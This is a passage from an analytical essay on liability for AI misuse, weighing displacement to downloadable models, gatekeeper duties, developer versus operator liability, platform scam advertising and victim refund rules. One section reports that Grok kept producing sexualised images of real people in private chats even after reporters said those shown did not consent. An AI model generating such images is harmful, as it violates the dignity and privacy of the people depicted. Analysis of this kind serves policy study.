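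These models also bring large benefits. People can run them on their own hardware, often much more cheaply than a hosted model, and use them to look for weaknesses in their own systems, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) explains. A hospital can use one without sending patients' records to an outside company. Researchers can examine how the models work, and a few large companies have less power over who may use AI.

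Many people who benefit from a model pay its developer nothing. Legal scholars call these benefits externalised, and Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability law should take them into account. In the Hand formula, losing these benefits should count as part of the burden of withholding a model, even though the developer loses no revenue from them.

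There is good evidence that attackers could move to downloadable models. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Z.ai also gave trusted partners access first, but it made the model downloadable within weeks.

It is much less clear whether attackers have moved. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed in early October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after people could download it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time. An attacker who runs a model on his own machine also leaves no record with the developer, so investigators may never learn which model he used.

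### Displacement and the Hand formula

Displacement affects whether a safeguard is worth its cost. In an invented example, five companies offer similar hosted models. At each company, a filter would cost $4 million a year and block misuse that would do $10 million of harm.

| Who installs the filter | Cost | Harm blocked | Share that moves elsewhere | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
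| One company | $4m | $10m | 70% | $3m | −$1m |
| All five, with only a weak downloadable model available | $20m | $50m | 30% | $35m | +$15m |
| All five, with a strong downloadable model available | $20m | $50m | 80% | $10m | −$10m |

If only one of the five companies installs a filter, most of its scammers move to the other four, so the filter isn't worth the $4 million it costs. A rule that binds all five makes the same filter well worth its cost, because scammers then have fewer good alternatives. In either case, the filters break even when 60 percent of the harm moves elsewhere. The rule helps by reducing the share that moves, but it stops helping if a downloadable model it doesn't cover is nearly as good as the hosted ones.

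The share that moves elsewhere should measure harm rather than people. If half the scammers switch to a downloadable model but do half as much damage as before because it is hard to run, only a quarter of the original harm has moved.

A court that applied the Hand formula to each company separately would therefore excuse all five, since each could truthfully argue that its own filter would have achieved little. The court would do better to ask what the precaution would achieve if the whole industry took it. This fits the principle that a company's carelessness is not excused because the rest of its industry is careless too.

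Under strict liability, all five companies would install the filter. Each would spend $4 million on it and save $10 million in damages, because a company doesn't pay for harm that moves to a rival. Installing the filter is the right result in the table's second row but the wrong one in the third, where most of the misuse moves to a model whose developer may be beyond the courts' reach.

The third row may also describe the future rather than the present. In that case, filters on the hosted models can be worth having for the months before a strong downloadable model arrives, especially if developers also help potential victims make repairs during that time.

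### Harm avoided per dollar

The published figures allow comparisons between two versions of the same safeguard. For example, Anthropic's 2026 filter almost certainly costs less than its 2025 filter and inconveniences fewer honest users. The figures don't show whether additional money should be spent on a filter, an identity check or a volunteer who repairs software. Researchers measured data filtering in steps of hostile retraining, classifiers in flaws per thousand attempts and Glasswing in repairs, and nobody has converted any of these measurements into harm avoided.

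Glasswing shows how hard the conversion would be. Dividing the initial $104 million by the 629 confirmed repairs gives about $165,000 per repair, but that number means very little because the credits also paid for the partners' work on their own software, and the partners may not have used them all. Even with a correct cost per repair, one would need to know how likely an attacker was to exploit each flaw and how much damage would have followed. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to criminals, or the repairs may have come in time.

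A voice service could learn more by introducing a consent check in a few countries first and comparing fraud reports there with those from similar countries. It would also need reports about rival services, because otherwise it would count scams that had moved to a rival as prevented. Developers are in the best position to run such trials, but liability may give them a reason not to, since a record of the scams a check failed to stop could be used against them in court. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating the risks of their models and disclosing what they find.

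## What deployers and platforms can prevent, and the case for making them answer

A voice service that turns away a scammer rarely learns whether he gave up or found another tool. A money-transfer firm may learn more, because the scammer still has to collect the money.

### Who can see what

A deployer decides what a model is for. It writes the model's standing instructions, chooses which features to offer and decides who may open an account. A platform can see where harmful material goes, but it has no control over how people make it.

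| Party | Can see | Usually can't see | Can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Requests arriving through many deployers, and new tricks for getting round safeguards | Who the deployers' customers are and what they do with the output | An ability of the model, or a deployer's access to it |
| Deployer | A customer's identity, payments and history | How the developer trained the model, and the customer's accounts elsewhere | A feature or an account |
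| Platform | Copies, complaints, recipients and payments | The original request, the tool, and whether the person shown consented | An audience or a payment |

Suppose a man clones a young woman's voice for a scam. The developer sees an ordinary request. The deployer sees that he opened his account this morning and has already cloned 30 voices. The money-transfer firm sees five strangers sending money to the same person in Mexico. Each business has better evidence than the one before it, but gets it later, when there is less time to prevent the harm.

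The developer has advantages too. If it discovers that people are using a trick to misuse its model through one deployer, it can protect all the others. A social network can't tell from a sexual picture whether the woman posed for it.

### Kraakman's four conditions

A gatekeeper is an intermediary who can stop a wrong by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people for failing to do so. He was mainly interested in lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied his four conditions to the internet:

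1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. They can and will stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have.
4. The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also took account of the costs to innocent people who depend on the gatekeeper.

The transfer firm in Deborah Del Mastro's case meets the first two conditions. The scammer is out of reach, and a firm that charges for each transfer earns its fee on scams too (though some countries make banks refund victims). Whether it meets the third condition depends on who has the duty. Del Mastro couldn't send the money from a Safeway but could from a Walgreens, so a duty on one shop would achieve little. A duty on every transfer firm would be harder to avoid, although the scammer could still have asked for gift cards.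 A one-day hold easily meets the fourth condition because the firm doesn't have to detect anything, but the hold also delays honest customers.

A nudification site doesn't have to detect anything either, since it sells fake nudes. The third condition is hard to meet, because closing one site sends its customers to another, and someone with an open-weight image model doesn't need a site at all. The first condition is also doubtful in Kelley's case. She knew who the man was, so a law against making such pictures might have deterred him.

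The break-in also fails the third condition if the attacker can download an equally good model.

The shooting fails the fourth condition unless the warning signs are very clear. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning violence. A detector that catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would report 90 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. The police could not investigate them all, and people who are frightened or ill might stop confiding in the chatbot.

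Zittrain takes three roles from Kraakman: whistleblower, bouncer and chaperone. A whistleblower reports a user to the police. A bouncer turns people away by a simple test, as when a money transfer firm refuses payments to a known scammer. A chaperone knows its clients well enough to supervise them closely, which a deployer with a few hundred business customers might manage but the operator of a free chatbot could not.

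Zittrain's history also shows how liability can discourage supervision. In 1991, an American court ruled that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because the judge considered it a passive conduit. In 1995, another court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy screened its message boards. Prodigy would have been safer from lawsuits if it had screened less. Congress removed that incentive the next year, but a law that held AI deployers liable only if they monitored their users would bring it back.

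### Lichtman and Posner's case for liability

Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, argue that internet service providers should bear some liability for the viruses their subscribers spread. They reason, much as Coase did, that an employer need not be liable for a delivery driver's accidents if the driver can pay for them and bargain easily with the employer. But if the driver has no money, the employer can leave the loss with him, and it then falls on the victim, whom he can't compensate.

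Lichtman and Posner argue that the law should consider making someone else liable when wrongdoers are out of reach or the parties can't bargain. They then ask whether that other party can detect or deter the wrong, which is a question of care. They also ask whether liability would make it take account of harm that its business unavoidably causes, which is a question of activity level.

A transfer firm has some control over scams, and it may offer more instant transfers abroad than it would if it paid for the resulting losses. As the firm's customer, Del Mastro could in principle have bargained with it, paying extra for a delay or for insurance, but few people buy protection against a kidnapping they don't expect.

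Lichtman and Posner don't think control is enough to justify liability. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring its customers, but the loss of privacy and the interference with honest calls would probably be worse than the crank calls. The same objection applies to requiring phone companies to monitor calls for cloned voices. It is much weaker against requiring them to check that a caller's number is genuine, which they can do without listening to calls.

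Courts are also suspicious of businesses that arrange not to have control. Some taxi companies make each cab a separate corporation to limit what a victim can collect. A deployer could similarly delete its records so it never learns what its users are doing. Sometimes the aim is to avoid liability, but a law firm's clients have a good reason to want their records deleted, so a court would need to ask why the deployer did it.

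American courts have been reluctant to hold platforms liable for their users' misuse. In March 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hold the internet provider Cox liable merely for failing to cut off subscribers who infringed copyright, according to Reason's *Unanimous Supreme Court Says Internet Service Provider Not Liable* (2026). That was a copyright case, so it doesn't settle who should answer for scams.

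### Why an intermediary might block too much

*Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani, 2002) argues that full liability would make intermediaries too strict. In one of its examples, the rock group Metallica sued Yale University in April 2000 because students were using its network to swap music through Napster, and Yale promptly blocked the service. Yale faced the legal risk, while the students got most of the benefit of using Napster, including the benefit of any lawful uses.

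Suppose a scam transfer costs the victim $500, while an honest transfer produces $40 in benefits, with $36 going to the sender and $4 to the transfer firm as profit. The firm also earns $4 when the transfer is a scam.

| Chance of a scam | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Best decision | Firm with no liability | Firm liable for every scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.50 | $39.80 | Send | Sends | Sends |
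| 3% | $15 | $38.80 | Send | Sends | Blocks |
| 20% | $100 | $32 | Block | Sends | Blocks |

With no liability, the firm sends the transfer in the last row, which it should block. With full liability, it blocks the transfer in the middle row, because it compares $15 in expected damages with its own $4 and ignores the sender's $36.

One of Hamdani's remedies keeps strict liability but reduces the damages. If the firm paid $54 for each scam instead of $500, it would block transfers with more than a 7.4 percent chance of being scams, which is the right cut-off here. But this works only when an intermediary loses money on each customer it turns away. Hamdani contrasts auction sites, which earn more when an item sells for more, with universities, which give students free access. Yale earned nothing from a download, so even small damages would have made blocking the cheaper choice. Reduced damages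 would also leave $446 of the scam victim's loss uncompensated.

Another remedy is for a court or regulator to decide how much monitoring is enough, so that a firm that meets the standard has no reason to block more. But the court or regulator then has to estimate the right cut-off.

Lichtman and Posner reply that sellers in competitive markets generally earn little on their last sale, and that nobody thinks this excuses them from liability. The transfer firm could charge $15 more for a transfer with a 3 percent risk, and an honest sender would still want to send the money. Lichtman and Posner think the real problem is externalised benefits, which go to people other than the customer, and they would address it by subsidising users. No city would suspend its health code for a busy restaurant just because the restaurant brings customers to the shops next door.

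That is a good answer for a firm that can charge more for risky transactions. It is less convincing for a free chatbot or social network, which has no price to raise and loses almost nothing by refusing a doubtful request. For those services, a standard of care seems safer than liability for every loss.

The two sides also disagree about how much service intermediaries should offer. Hamdani assumes that intermediaries should not cut back because of wrongs they can't prevent. Lichtman and Posner think liability can be a useful way to make them cut back if the business unavoidably causes significant harm.

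### Should the operator or the developer pay?

Deployers also depend on the quality of the model they use. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study how liability affects both the developer's investment and the care taken by the operator, meaning the professional or business that relies on the AI. Their model is about AI errors, not malice. One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to perform surgery:

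1. A safe treatment is worth 0 to the doctor and surgery is worth V. With probability q, surgery is the wrong choice. It then harms the patient by H, which is more than V, and costs the doctor d in reputation.
2. The AI's advice is reliable with probability ρ. Otherwise the AI hallucinates, and its advice is no better than a coin toss.
3. The doctor can check the advice at a cost of k. If the AI has hallucinated, checking reveals this with probability m.
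4. Before selling the system, the developer can pay to raise ρ. The doctor knows how reliable such systems usually are but can't see whether this developer has done better.

If the doctor is liable, she bears all the consequences of her decision, so she checks the advice whenever checking is worth the effort. But the developer has no reason to improve the system, because the doctor won't pay more for an improvement she can't see.

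If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest. But the doctor can pass the loss on by following the AI's advice, so she will often check too little. A doctor with a lot of reputation at stake may instead check too much, or avoid surgery that would be worth the risk.

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8, k = 0.2 and a cost for improving the system. Their formulas give the following results, where the total is all benefits minus all harm and costs.

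| Reliability before investment | If the doctor is liable | Total | If the developer is liable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | She doesn't use the AI | 0 | She doesn't use the AI | 0 |
| 40% | She checks advice to operate | 0.81 | Reliability rises to 55%, and she doesn't check | 0.60 |
| 80% | She checks advice to operate | 2.04 | Reliability rises to 89%, and she doesn't check | 2.19 |
| 90% | She doesn't check | 2.36 | Reliability rises to 98%, and she doesn't check | 2.60 |

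With these figures, developer liability becomes the better rule once starting reliability reaches about 65 percent. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that operator liability can be the better rule only if it induces the operator to supervise the AI. They also prove that developer liability is always better once the technology is reliable enough, because supervision is then worth little and only a liable developer will keep improving the system.

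The result depends on the developer's investment being hidden. If the doctor could see how reliable the system was, she would pay for improvements, and making her liable would lead both of them to take appropriate precautions. Trustworthy public tests would therefore strengthen the case for operator liability.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the doctor checked the advice. This gives her a strong reason to check, sometimes even when checking isn't worthwhile. But a court would have to verify that she had checked, and if the system became so good that she stopped checking, the developer would escape liability and stop investing.

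For misuse, the closest equivalent to the doctor is an honest deployer that supervises its users rather than the AI's advice. Putting the loss on a deployer makes little sense if it won't lead the deployer to supervise those users. A two-person company may lack the staff to monitor accounts, and the model assumes that everyone can pay damages. Hidden investment is a problem here too, because if a deployer can't tell how much a developer has spent on safeguards, making only the deployer liable gives the developer little reason to spend more.

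The conclusion about better technology doesn't apply as easily to misuse. Scammers look for the laxest deployer, whereas hallucinations occur regardless of how carefully a doctor checks. A more accurate model may also be more useful to scammers. The safeguards would have to improve instead, and faster than people's ways of getting round them.

### Sexual images on X and elsewhere

Around the start of 2026, users of X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. They could make the request in a public reply, and the picture would appear beneath the woman's own post. Grok produced an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days, or about 140 a minute.

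On 9 January, X limited these public requests to paying subscribers. Five days later, it said that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters (2026) tested the change in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* and found that Grok was posting far fewer of these images publicly but still often made them in private chats. It complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month, even though the reporters had said that the people pictured did not consent. The test was small, but it suggests that the company had done more to keep the images out of its public feed than to stop Grok from making them.

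The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours after the person shown in it reports that they didn't consent to its publication. The requirement took effect on 19 May 2026 and covers AI-made images. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The rule sensibly relies on the victim to report the lack of consent, which the platform can't see for itself. But the victim has to find the image first, and at Grok's January pace, users would make another 400,000 images in those 48 hours.

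The Act could also cause the excessive blocking that Hamdani feared. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise a platform that ignores a valid report, while the law protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith. A platform that is unsure whether a report is valid will therefore usually find it cheaper to remove the picture.

The European Union has banned nudification apps. The ban, which also covers AI-generated sexual abuse images of children, has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Banning the tools suits a case like Kelley's, where a removal duty would have done nothing because the man never posted the pictures. It will do less about models that people have already downloaded.

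### When the scammer is the platform's customer

Hamdani's intermediaries block too much because they gain little from their users, but an advertising platform may block too little because scammers pay it for every advertisement. Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, point out that attracting more users increases both a platform's advertising revenue and the harm. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that the money platforms make from bad actors and the feasibility of automated monitoring undermine the economic case for broad immunity.

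The best-known figures come from internal documents at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Reuters (2025) reported in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* that Meta had projected earning about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In another document, Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. These figures cover all such advertisements, whether or not they were made with AI.

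Meta replied that the documents gave a selective picture and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. It also said the 10 percent estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, but it didn't provide a corrected figure. The true share of revenue may therefore be well below 10 percent, though even 2 percent would be more than $3 billion a year.

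According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud. That threshold would serve the public only if banning one honest advertiser did as much damage as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in place. Meta charged higher prices to suspected advertisers who fell below the threshold. This may discourage some scammers, but Meta earns more from any who stay.

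The documents also indicated that in early 2025 the team that vetted advertisers could not take steps that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue. Meta said this was not a hard limit. It expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam advertisements with the greatest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. A fine that small gives a company little financial reason to drop the revenue.

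Reuters later reported Meta's own estimates of the cost of more thorough screening in *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2025). Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who remained unverified could cost up to 4.8 percent of revenue, or nearly $8 billion a year based on its 2024 revenue.

The $2 billion belongs in the Hand formula as a precaution cost, but much of the $8 billion may not. Meta loses the same amount whether a departing advertiser is legitimate or fraudulent, while society loses only when a legitimate one leaves. If Meta had to compensate victims for scams that reasonable screening would have stopped, fraudulent advertisements would become less profitable for Meta. Meta would also have a reason not to screen too harshly, which Yale lacked, because it would lose revenue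 from every legitimate advertiser it turned away.

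## What potential victims can do, and whether compensation makes them careless

Some scams will reach their targets even if banks and social networks screen well, and those people then have to protect themselves. How much care to expect of them depends on how much time and money it takes and how well it works. It may also depend on who bears the loss, since people who expect a refund have less reason to be careful.

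### What each precaution costs

Calling back on a known number is a strong defence against a cloned voice because nobody has to recognise the fake, and businesses can require it. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent scammers about $25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and several colleagues were deepfakes. The employee had doubted the first message but was reassured by seeing familiar faces. A rule that someone must ring the finance chief's usual number before any large payment would probably have prevented the loss.

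Even a brief precaution can be expensive when a whole country takes it. If each of about 260 million American adults spent ten minutes a year agreeing on a family code word and practising it, the time would be worth $867 million at $20 an hour. That is nearly as much as the $893 million in AI-related scam losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025, and a code word would prevent only some of those losses. However, true losses are higher than reported ones, and the advice would be better value if only the people most likely to be targeted followed it.

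Banks can make checking cheaper. One British bank added a notice to its app that shows whether the bank is really on the phone to the customer. The bank also introduced new detection rules, and reports of scammers posing as its staff fell by more than 70 percent, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). (APP stands for authorised push payment, in which a scammer tricks customers into sending the money themselves.)

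The cost of updating software depends on how often updates arrive. If the accountancy firm spends $200 on each update, it spends $200 a year if updates are annual and $2,400 if they are monthly. The Record reports that the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws.

A woman can do little to prevent sexual deepfakes short of keeping her pictures out of public view. Even sharing them only with friends did not protect Molly Kelley. A candidate for office can't hide her face, and a teacher's school may have put her portrait online. A woman who discovers a fake can use StopNCII, a free service that sends a digital fingerprint of the picture to participating platforms so they can block copies. This limits how far the picture spreads, but it can't prevent someone from making it.

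### Recognising a fake

People are poor at telling synthetic faces from real ones. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked 315 people to judge 128 faces each. They were right 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 219 people, who received training and feedback after each answer, reached 59 percent.

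Results for voices are only a little better. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai and colleagues, 2023) found that 529 listeners caught 73 percent of fake clips, and that hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested more recent clones. Listeners recognised a clone as artificial about 60 percent of the time, and thought a clone and a real recording came from the same person about 80 percent of the time.

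These participants knew that some of the faces or voices were fake, and nobody was threatening their children, so a parent in Deborah Del Mastro's position would probably do worse.

Suspicion also leads people to doubt real calls. Suppose one in 100 urgent calls that seem to come from relatives is fake, and a parent catches 60 percent of the fakes but doubts 20 percent of the real calls. She will doubt 33 real calls for every fake she catches. She can settle the matter by calling the relative back, if the relative answers.

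### What training achieves

Many employers send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords, and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. They sent ten such emails over eight months. Employees assigned to training clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than those assigned to none. Most spent a minute or less on the lesson.

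The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients fell for an email about an Outlook password, but about 31 percent fell for one about holiday policy. A scammer who uses AI to write and test many versions could therefore raise the success rate by much more than training lowers it.

The trial also found no sign that employees who had recently completed the hospital's compulsory yearly course did better. This comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence. But if such a course takes an hour and staff time costs $40 an hour, training 19,500 people costs $780,000 a year.

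Training may even backfire. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a field study at a large company, half the participants could see a lesson after clicking on a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. The researchers warned that the lessons might have made people more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that such training can make employees overconfident, and that rewarding them for good results does not help.

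### What good security practice could prevent

The evidence on organisations' technical defences is much more encouraging. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

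This is compatible with the poor results of training, because an engineer only has to delete a forgotten key once, while an employee has to judge every email correctly.

However, the finding covers only the attacks the NCSC saw, and current attack tools are noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, which the agency warns may change. The finding also doesn't mean that every precaution is worth its cost. Still, in *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. We should expect some underinvestment when a break-in hurts other people, such as the accountancy firm's clients.

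### Displacement between victims

Victims can also take more care than is best for society. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, showed that it matters whether thieves can see a precaution before they choose a target. A visible alarm may send the burglar next door, so people may spend too much on alarms. A hidden precaution can't divert a thief, but if enough people have one, stealing becomes less profitable everywhere. Individuals ignore this benefit to their neighbours and spend too little. For the same reason, they can spend too little on visible precautions if these discourage theft altogether.

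Suppose a visible precaution costs a firm $200 and reduces its expected losses by $500, but shifts $400 of those losses to other firms. The firm will buy it, even though total losses fall by only $100, less than the precaution costs. Suppose a hidden precaution also costs $200, but saves the firm only $100 while reducing other firms' losses by $600. The firm won't buy it, even though it would reduce total losses by $700.

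Two studies of car theft measured these effects. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) examined LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, and car theft fell sharply in cities where it was available. Owners who installed it received less than a tenth of the total benefit. In Mexico, Ford put LoJack into certain new models in some states, so thieves could work out which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent, but a rise in thefts of unprotected cars in neighbouring states offset 18 percent of the reduction.

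Calling back to check on a child resembles installing LoJack, a hidden car tracker, because criminals can't tell in advance who has taken the precaution. If most parents called back, fake kidnappings would make little money, and even parents who didn't call back would be safer. Too few people will make the effort for their own benefit alone, which is an argument for spending public money on teaching them to do it.

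AI may reduce displacement. Del Mastro's caller spent five and a half hours on her, and if she had hung up, he could have spent that time on somebody else. An AI agent with a list of 3,000 firms can try all of them, so a firm that installs its updates doesn't make the agent any more likely to attack the next one. But people may still have to negotiate ransoms or collect the money, and as long as their time is scarce, some displacement will remain.

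*Blaming the Victim* (Ben-Shahar and Harel, 1995) also finds that potential victims can take too many or too few precautions, and suggests using criminal penalties to correct this. For example, an offender could receive a lighter sentence if the victim had been careless. This seems a poor remedy for scams, because police seldom catch the scammer, and lighter sentences for scamming easily frightened people would make them even better targets.

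### The moral hazard argument

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. Applied to scams, the argument is:

1. Customers know they will get their money back.
2. The refund covers nearly everything they would lose.
3. They therefore check less before they pay.
4. Their checks would have stopped scams that banks miss.
5. Banks don't improve their own checks enough to make up the difference.
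6. So refunds increase fraud.

A fall in fraud after a rule makes banks refund victims doesn't show that customers are as careful as before, because banks may be stopping more of the fraud. Suppose scammers make 1,000 attempts, each to steal £1,000. Customers see through 600 of them and banks stop 20 percent of the rest, so scammers take £320,000. After the rule, customers see through only 500, but banks stop half of the rest because they now pay for the losses. Scammers then take £250,000.

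### Britain's refund rule

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund customers whom scammers trick into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim. Firms can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, as City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* explains. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Before then, many large banks refunded victims under a voluntary code, but receiving firms paid nothing.

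The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the first year. The consultancy counted scams by payment date.

| | Before the rule | First year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments a month | about 39,600 | about 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of scam losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

The total value of scams was about 21 percent, or £73 million a year, below its 2023 level. Firms paid out about as much in refunds as before, because the higher refund rate applied to smaller total losses.

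It is hard to know how much of this the rule caused, because it applied to every firm at once. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size reduced their rates by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least reduced theirs by at most 23 percent. That fits the rule's incentives, although firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. Firms also told the evaluators that the rule had led them to do more against fraud. But in the same month the rule took effect, a change in the law let banks hold suspicious payments for up to 72 hours longer, which could have reduced fraud even without the refunds.

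The rule cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and paperwork, so Frontier Economics puts the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million. That benefit could disappear if the rule pushed fraud into payments it doesn't cover. Losses from scam payments sent abroad, which are outside the rule, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that entire increase, it reduced fraud by only £34 million overall, less than it cost. That assumption is pessimistic, and the two sets of figures use different dates. The calculation also leaves out the distress that victims avoided and the possibility that fraud would have grown without the rule.

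There is less evidence on how careful customers are. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule, and only half of scam victims asked for a refund. Most people can't have become careless because of a rule they hadn't heard of, but that could change as they learn about it. Refunds also don't undo all the harm, since 85 percent of victims in a survey reported long-term effects.

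The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms rejected 3 percent of claims for lack of care between October 2024 and March 2026, and it sees no sign that people have become significantly less careful. But the rejection rate is a weak measure of carelessness, because firms say the standard is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. Before the rule began, firms also warned that it would encourage people to invent scams (Payment Expert, 2026). They have rejected only 0.5 percent of claims by value as invented, though some suspect more claims were invented than they can prove.

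Before the rule, firms outside the voluntary code refunded less than the banks in it, but tended to have the highest fraud rates. If refunds mainly made customers careless, the banks that refunded more should have had more fraud. Those banks may have had better controls or different customers, but any effect of carelessness was too small to outweigh those differences.

More recent figures are worse. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded £316 million of authorised scam losses in the first half of 2026 (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026), up from £257.5 million a year earlier (PYMNTS, *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%*, 2025). Cases rose by 25 percent, from 110,747 to 138,345.

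UK Finance counts claims by the date a firm closes them, and investment scams can go unnoticed for more than a year, so some of the increase in losses may reflect older scams. Older scams can't explain much of the increase in cases, however, because 69 percent of cases were purchase scams, in which a buyer pays for goods that never arrive and usually notices soon.

In 2025, losses from impersonation and fake invoices fell to record lows, while losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The refund rule covers both groups, so it can't by itself explain why they moved in opposite directions. Banks may have become better at stopping impersonation, but they have much more trouble with purchase scams, which averaged about £690 in early 2026. One firm told Frontier Economics that prevention was "almost non-existent"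 for small one-off payments.

Carelessness would therefore do the most damage in purchase scams, because banks can't easily make up for it. The rule lets firms deduct up to £100 from each refund, which gives buyers some reason to be careful. Moral hazard might still explain part of the increase, but so could more online shopping and better tools for scammers.

A rough comparison with Ireland gives little support to the idea that refunds are the main cause of rising payment fraud. Ireland has no equivalent of Britain's refund rule, yet payment fraud there rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). UK Finance reported a 4 percent increase in Britain that year.

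### Other ways to share the loss

Other governments have been less generous to victims.

| Rule | Who pays the victim | If every business did its duty |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, from October 2024 | Sending and receiving firms, half each | The firms still pay |
| Singapore, from December 2024 | The bank if it broke a duty, otherwise the phone company if it did | The customer bears the loss |
| Australia, law passed in February 2025 | A bank, phone company or platform that broke a duty | The customer bears the loss |
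| European Union, agreed in November 2025 | The bank, if the scammer posed as the bank | The bank still pays for that kind of scam |

The British rule is close to strict liability, with a defence if the customer was grossly careless, while the Singaporean and Australian rules resemble negligence. The latter two give customers more reason to be careful, but a bank that meets its listed duties under them has no financial reason to do more.

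Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers phishing scams that let criminals make payments without the customer's permission. Among other things, it requires banks to block risky transactions for 12 hours after someone sets up a new digital security token. Losses from all scams in Singapore fell from about S$522 million in the first half of 2024 to S$456 million in the first half of 2025. The framework probably contributed little to the fall, because most of the money was lost by victims who made the payments themselves, whom it doesn't protect. In July 2025, the police also gained the power to restrict a victim's bank account if the victim refuses to believe that a scam is under way.

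In Australia, reported scam losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024, before parliament passed its scams law. The government had opened a National Anti-Scam Centre in 2023, and banks had agreed to improve their checks. Losses had previously been high even though victims bore nearly all of them. Australia's four largest banks refunded only 2 to 5 percent of scam losses in the year to June 2022, according to the country's financial regulator.

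The European rules do not apply yet, so their effects are unknown. Under them, an online platform that knows about fraudulent content and doesn't remove it will have to reimburse the bank that refunded the victim. In Britain, only payment firms have to contribute to refunds, although 58 percent of authorised scams in the first half of 2026 began online, according to Business Quarter.

### The cash-machine comparison

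*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) suggests that how careful a bank is depends on who has to pay for disputed cash machine withdrawals. When a customer in the United States denied making a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible without access to its systems.

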